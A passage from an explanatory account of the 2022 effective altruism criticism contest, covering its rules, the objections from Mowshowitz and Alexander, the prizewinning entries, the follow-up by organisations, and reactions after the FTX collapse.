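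The movement's growth was another reason for the contest. The organisers feared that newcomers would defer too much to established opinion, and that people would underestimate how many others privately shared their doubts. They quoted the opening talk at that year's EA Global, the movement's main conference, by MacAskill, a member of the team that ran the Future Fund. He had warned that social movements can turn into clubs in which shared beliefs mark who belongs, and that this gets stronger if people must "believe certain things" to get funding. His remark is the announcement's clearest link between the contest and the argument about money.

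The organisers also hoped that better criticism would give effective altruists more right to complain about bad criticism, which can misinform people who are just learning about the movement. They denied wanting to make EA look open-minded "in a performative way", and said they would reward useful work even if it was unpopular or hard for a general audience to follow.

The organizers also did not want every entry to call for caution. Like MacAskill in May, they thought EA could fail by being too timid, so entrants could argue that it was not weird enough or was too modest in its beliefs.

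The contest organisers warned against criticising a specific person's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking that person first, and suggested taking private complaints to CEA's Community Health team. This guidance protected people from speculation about their characters, but made the contest a poor place to raise concerns about how a particular leader or donor behaved.

### What the rules left out of the blueprint

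The rules followed much of Moorhouse's plan, including the size of the pool, the use of the Forum, anonymous entry and most of the criteria, but the contest did not use the mixed board of insiders and outsiders he had proposed. Moorhouse explained in a comment that the organizers had chosen judges from EA to show that its big institutions were invested in the contest, and because people who knew the movement well could best tell which criticisms it was underrating. He also doubted that every judge would strongly identify as an effective altruist, but some readers were not reassured.

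The organisers did not promise to disclose rejected entries. Anyone could see which tagged Forum posts had not won a prize, but entries submitted by form could remain private.

The organisers also did not plan a website to track what happened to each criticism. They asked entrants to name one to three people who most needed to read the piece, promised to pass it on where possible, and were interested in meeting the winners to discuss practical changes. Monrad had written in January that even the best critique is worthless without action, and the organisers described real changes as the contest's ultimate goal. But the rules did not require any EA organisation to respond to a winning entry, and they set no date for checking whether one had.

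## Objections to the rules, and what the contest produced, June 2022 onwards

Readers began to object to the rules within a day. On 2 June, a user called QixiSail commented under the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues that the most valuable critiques would probably come from people outside EA, who could see blind spots in its way of thinking and arguing. QixiSail asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside EA.

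### A panel of insiders

Besides defending the choice of judges, Moorhouse said the organisers were advertising the contest beyond the movement to reach outsiders, and that the referral bounty could cover writing that never mentioned effective altruism. If an argument looked promising but was hard to follow, they would contact the author and perhaps arrange a call. Applied Divinity Studies, one of the judges, was a little stricter. This judge was happy to give an award to a thread of tweets, but thought an entry that EA readers could not understand was unlikely to improve EA, and would mark entries down for mistakes that public information could have prevented. That standard is sensible for a contest meant to change members' minds, although it leaves outsiders with a lot of work to explain their arguments in terms EA readers understand.

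QixiSail also worried that long-standing members could lose friends or opportunities, because their experience might identify them even if they wrote anonymously. Moorhouse offered to help case by case, for instance by involving CEA's Community Health team or passing on a criticism in private. He offered no general protection, though it is hard to see what he could have promised.

The next day a user called One-time pad asked what percentage of the judges were longtermists. The user said almost all of them seemed to be, or worked somewhere that implied it, so the contest might pay people for "parroting back the status quo". Gavin Leech, another judge, sympathised but thought it mattered more how often the judges changed their minds when they met a good argument. That was a better test than counting longtermists, but outsiders had no way to apply it. Leech said he had been a socialist and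 had worked briefly in international development, and that most days he worried about existential risk without being a strong longtermist. Applied Divinity Studies asked in return how many judges were "neartermists", who prioritise present problems, and mentioned donating to such causes. Neither judge gave a percentage.

### Mowshowitz on the unquestioned assumptions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a more basic complaint. Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, argued that EA wants criticism of its tactics and mostly also of its strategy, but only from people who accept its framework. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the contest took as given, including:

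- **Utilitarianism:** other moral theories are at best mistakes.
- **Quantification:** what people can see and measure deserves the most attention.
- **Bureaucracy:** money should reach projects through applications and grants to organisations.
- **Selflessness:** you shouldn't value yourself, your family or your neighbours above anyone else.
- **Self-recommendation:** the movement and its methods deserve belief and support.
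- **Reputation:** EA should put a lot of effort into how others see it.

Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with 13 of the 21 but was a great fan of some others, such as doing what works and taking existential risk seriously.

The rules did not tell entrants to accept these assumptions, and they explicitly welcomed broad criticism of EA. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the rules, read literally, contradicted him. He objected to the impression the wording gave, which he did not think the organisers had intended. For example, most of the text explaining the "critical" criterion assured writers that they need not disagree with their target, which looked to him like a request to soften their criticism. Moorhouse had promised that clarification in March, in response to Ardenlk's objection that a prize for criticism would push people towards negative conclusions.

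The request for constructive entries bothered Mowshowitz more. In many organisations, people keep quiet about a problem until they have a solution, and he thought this criterion would also discourage writers who had found a deep flaw but did not know what to do about it. The rules did say it was fine just to point out where something was going wrong, but he doubted that the judges would treat such entries equally. He wanted them to ignore the list of virtues and ask only whether an entry had changed their minds. He could accept a panel of insiders if they judged that way, because they were the people whose minds needed changing, but he wanted some outsiders on the panel if it was going to mark entries against a list.

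One Forum reader complained that Mowshowitz stated strong disagreements without giving reasons, which made it hard to learn from them. Mowshowitz answered that he would never have finished the post if he had explained them all, and that the explanations would have become the subject of the discussion. His reasons are understandable, but his main claim remains untested because he did not submit the fundamental critique he said the contest would discourage.

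The panel gave Mowshowitz $1,000. The judges liked the list of assumptions as a starting point for discussion, but they found the post long and rather convoluted, and many disagreed with it. One judge basically agreed with him. Another was impressed by the list and found only two errors in it, but still classed the post as one to disagree with. The judges could not apply their usual rule on conflicts of interest because all of them had a conflict, though at least one stepped aside anyway.

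### Alexander on which criticism hurts

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had expected somebody to write a post like this. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, Alexander (2022) argued that people in power find sweeping criticism easier to accept than specific criticism. Psychiatrists, he wrote, will cheerfully agree that their field is systemically racist, but they get annoyed if someone asks why they prescribe esketamine instead of ordinary ketamine. Unlike the charge of racism, which accuses nobody in particular, the question implies that the doctor being asked is failing patients and ought to learn about a different drug.

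Within EA, Alexander compared an essay that faulted the movement for individualist and dualist thinking with Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform. Sempere had estimated that about $200 million of grants did less good than the funder's other grants in global health and development. Alexander could not have predicted that conclusion before reading the review, could name people who would lose status if it was right, and could see what to do about it, none of which was true of the other essay. He added that new paradigms tend to start from small anomalies, such as the slight error in Newton's prediction of Mercury's orbit, and rarely from general calls for a new paradigm.

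Alexander was probably right that specific criticism is the kind that hurts, although he inferred this mostly from the tone of the replies to Sempere. But Mowshowitz was asking which kind the contest would invite and reward, and a community can reward specific criticism that hurts while neglecting questions about its foundations. In *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism* (2022), Alexander printed a response in which Mowshowitz explained that he had gone through the rules in such detail because, when he made the point in a tweet, people asked him to say exactly what was wrong.

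### The prizes

The organisers announced the results at the start of October. They had received 341 submissions, 105 of them through the form. They disqualified about 45, usually because they predated the March cut-off. About 60 became finalists. Nicole Ross had left the panel because of other commitments, and Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai had joined it. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, with at least two for every submission and at least four for each winner of a larger prize. Some honourable mentions therefore depended on the opinions of two people, and the organisers warned readers not to treat them as strong endorsements.

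The prizes came to $120,000 for 31 entries, $20,000 more than the organisers had set aside in June:

| Tier | Winning entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|
| Top prizes | 4 | $65,000 |
| Runners-up | 7 | $35,000 |
| Honourable mentions | 20 | $20,000 |
| Total | 31 | $120,000 |

The panel did not award the separate $100,000 prize for work likely to cause a very significant change of course.

Alex Bates won $25,000 for two posts, one on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and one on how to handle uncertainty in such models. Bates, who claimed to be a relative outsider, rebuilt the model, found some minor errors and argued that GiveWell should do the kind of uncertainty analysis that is standard in health economics. The judges were unsure whether this should change GiveWell's recommendations. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new framework for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about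 choices that affect who will exist.

The other $20,000 prize went to Jennifer Lin for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which many longtermists relied on to judge when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with biological quantities, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all of evolution. Lin questioned whether the AI architectures of 2022 would scale that far. The evolutionary figure is supposed to be an upper bound, but Lin pointed out that it only works as one if researchers can specify a set of algorithms that contains a successful one and that a computer can search efficiently, which nobody knew how to do. The judges admired the review but wished it had given more help to people who had to make decisions in the meantime. One judge came away less convinced by the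 evolutionary argument as a reason to expect transformative AI by 2100.

The panel rewarded criticism of powerful organisations, including the one that supported the contest. An anonymous author won $5,000 for a long critique of CEA's community-building work, which described understaffed projects, too few evaluations and poor public communication. Judges with a conflict of interest stepped aside. The rest thought the recommendations were rather generic and that many of the problems dated from an earlier, turbulent period. Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy also won $5,000. Including Bates's two critiques, criticism of particular organisations earned $44,000, more than a third of the prize money.

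Broader critiques won smaller prizes. Tyler Alterman received $5,000 for an account of how treating everything as a means to doing good had made him miserable, and Michael Nielsen received the same for "Notes on effective altruism". Nielsen described "EA judo", in which effective altruists answer a valid criticism by saying that the critic has just helped to make EA more effective. The term also describes the contest fairly well, since it rewarded criticism as a way to improve EA. Several judges used the term afterwards.

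One judge, a leftist who rejects consequentialism, had doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful criticism of EA's foundations but was pleasantly surprised. The judge still found some kinds of criticism missing, above all well-informed socialist and anarchist critiques written in terms effective altruists could appreciate. The most vocal online critics had stayed away, perhaps because they saw no reason to improve a movement they thought should disappear. The judge would have framed the contest differently, and liked Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of people strongly opposed to EA.

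Another judge, who read 170 entries, counted dozens of new points but thought most people had repeated old ones, some dating back to 2011. Academics often criticised the EA of 2015 or earlier. This judge also thought the contest had led people to present ordinary disagreements and small improvements as capital-C Criticisms, much as Ardenlk had feared.

### What organisations did with the results

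On 4 September, a few days after the deadline, a user called Locke asked in the comments on the announcement by Vaintrob and colleagues how EA's main institutions planned to act on the critiques. Locke had noticed a pattern of people pointing out problems and nothing changing. AnonymousEAForumAccount, who wrote the prizewinning critique of CEA, suggested that the largest organisations later report whether they had changed anything, and that the critics say whether anyone had addressed their concerns, because it would otherwise be hard to tell whether the contest had been "kabuki theater". The organisers did not reply to either of them there.

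The best-documented effect came from an entry that won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant re-examined GiveWell's estimate of the value of treating children for parasitic worms, which depends heavily on how long the benefits last. They argued that GiveWell had not allowed enough for the benefits fading over time. Alex Cohen of GiveWell agreed that correcting this would lower the estimate, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. He also expected the work to change some future funding decisions. The judges thought the three researchers might have overestimated the fading, and the researchers might well have done the work without a prize.

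Other effects are harder to trace. In June, Leech had given the example of a debate years earlier between left-wing Oxford students and 80,000 Hours staff. He thought the critics had the weaker case overall but were right that EA neglected systemic change and concentrated on what was easy to measure, and that EA had since moved towards their position. When another user complained that the movement had never acknowledged this, Leech agreed, but said that no single person decides when a movement shifts, so there is nobody to give the critics credit. If he is right, the contest may have had effects that no survey of organisations would detect, though this also makes the claim hard to disprove.

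The organisers did arrange a follow-up in one case. Sempere won $1,000 for a private critique of an organisation the announcement did not name. The organisers encouraged him to report within 12 months on how it had responded, or to publish the critique if it had not dealt with the main points. The judge who read 170 entries also announced an "EA Bug Tracker", similar to the website Moorhouse had once proposed, to keep valid criticisms in view.

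GiveWell was already running its own Change Our Mind Contest, open until 31 October, and invited people to resubmit their critiques of its work. The EA contest's organisers do not seem to have held a second contest or published the kind of review that AnonymousEAForumAccount wanted.

### FTX and the essay that did not win

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about six weeks after the contest's organisers announced the winners. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

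One pseudonymous entry, "The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest", had been about Bankman-Fried. It argued that a movement so dependent on very rich donors has a motive to adopt political and moral views that suit them. It complained that 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably while his donations supported EA, and asked readers to be sceptical wherever money, prestige or friendship might affect what effective altruists said. One judge disagreed with some of its claims but listed it among the entries worth reading that had not won a prize.

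The essay was mainly about EA's incentives, so it would be unfair to say that the panel ignored a warning of fraud. A prize in October would hardly have revealed what was happening to FTX customers' money. But the panel was badly placed to judge the essay, because the recusal rules dealt with judges who had a conflict over a particular entry, whereas the whole contest depended on the donor in question. The judges did give $1,000 to Jan Kulveit's "Ways money can make things worse", which used stylised examples to discuss how funding can distort a community, so they were evidently willing to reward the general argument.

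On 17 November a user asked under the contest announcement whether the revelations about Bankman-Fried called for reconsidering the contest, and got no reply. The organisers had planned to contact all the winners by 8 October, so they may have paid many of them before the crash. It is not publicly known whether they had paid everyone, or whether any winner later had to return the money.

A LessWrong commenter wrote that the contest had done nothing to stop the FTX disaster and called Mowshowitz's post one of his most prophetic. Mowshowitz thought the $1,000 prize had in a sense proved his point, but he considered the post "largely a failed experiment" because it had not changed people's minds, and said he would not bother to write it again.

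### Verdicts after the collapse

Cremer was harsher about the contest. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, a 2023 article for Vox, she wrote that EAs had "patted themselves on the back" for holding an essay competition and had changed nothing that could have made a difference. According to *The good delusion* (2022), a German magazine had introduced its readers to effective altruism through her in 2017, describing her as a 22-year-old who had given up small acts of generosity for more effective ones. By her own account, she never called herself an effective altruist.

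She had in mind the changes she had proposed to MacAskill in February 2022. She thought two of them, rewards for whistleblowers and democratic control of grants, would probably have reduced EA's exposure to Bankman-Fried. She admitted that standard safeguards can fail, as they did at Enron, where managers evaded a thorough system for reporting conflicts of interest.

She judges the contest in only part of a sentence and doesn't mention GiveWell's response. But she was right on her main point, that the contest rewarded people for writing about institutions without giving anyone new power over them.

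Readers discussed her article under a link posted by Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*. The user JWS thought she had raised legitimate concerns despite a few potshots, and hoped the community would act on those it agreed with. Kulveit replied that professional investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank, with far more expertise and money at stake, had also missed the problems at FTX, so it was odd to expect effective altruists to catch them. Griffes answered that the investors had been rushing to close deals, while prominent effective altruists had known and mentored Bankman-Fried for years. Kulveit's defence works for an ordinary member or grantee, but less well for the people who advised Bankman-Fried, and he conceded that they could probably have judged the people involved better than the investors did.

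A group calling itself ConcernedEAs made the most detailed case that EA listens selectively. In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023), the group distinguished shallow critiques, which propose small technical changes in insiders' language, from deep ones, which call for major changes or challenge prominent people and their ideas. They thought EA welcomed shallow critiques far more. They cited a comment with well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, which its author deleted after heavy downvoting, and the unrewarded essay, whose author had used a pseudonym for fear of damage to their career. The group stayed anonymous for similar reasons. In a companion post that begins "It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?", they wrote that many effective altruists probably agreed with them but could not say so without risking jobs and funding.

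The prize list only partly fits this account. Bates and Lin wrote technical reviews, but Gloor wanted to rebuild a branch of ethics, Nielsen questioned EA as a way of life, and Sempere criticised the movement's largest surviving funder. One Forum commenter said that, in their experience, people would happily discuss a mistake in a formula but resisted practical criticism, especially of named individuals, and took this to be Alexander's point as well. This distinction fits the contest better, since the rules had warned entrants against criticising individuals' actions or motives, and the essay about the movement's best-known donor won no prize.
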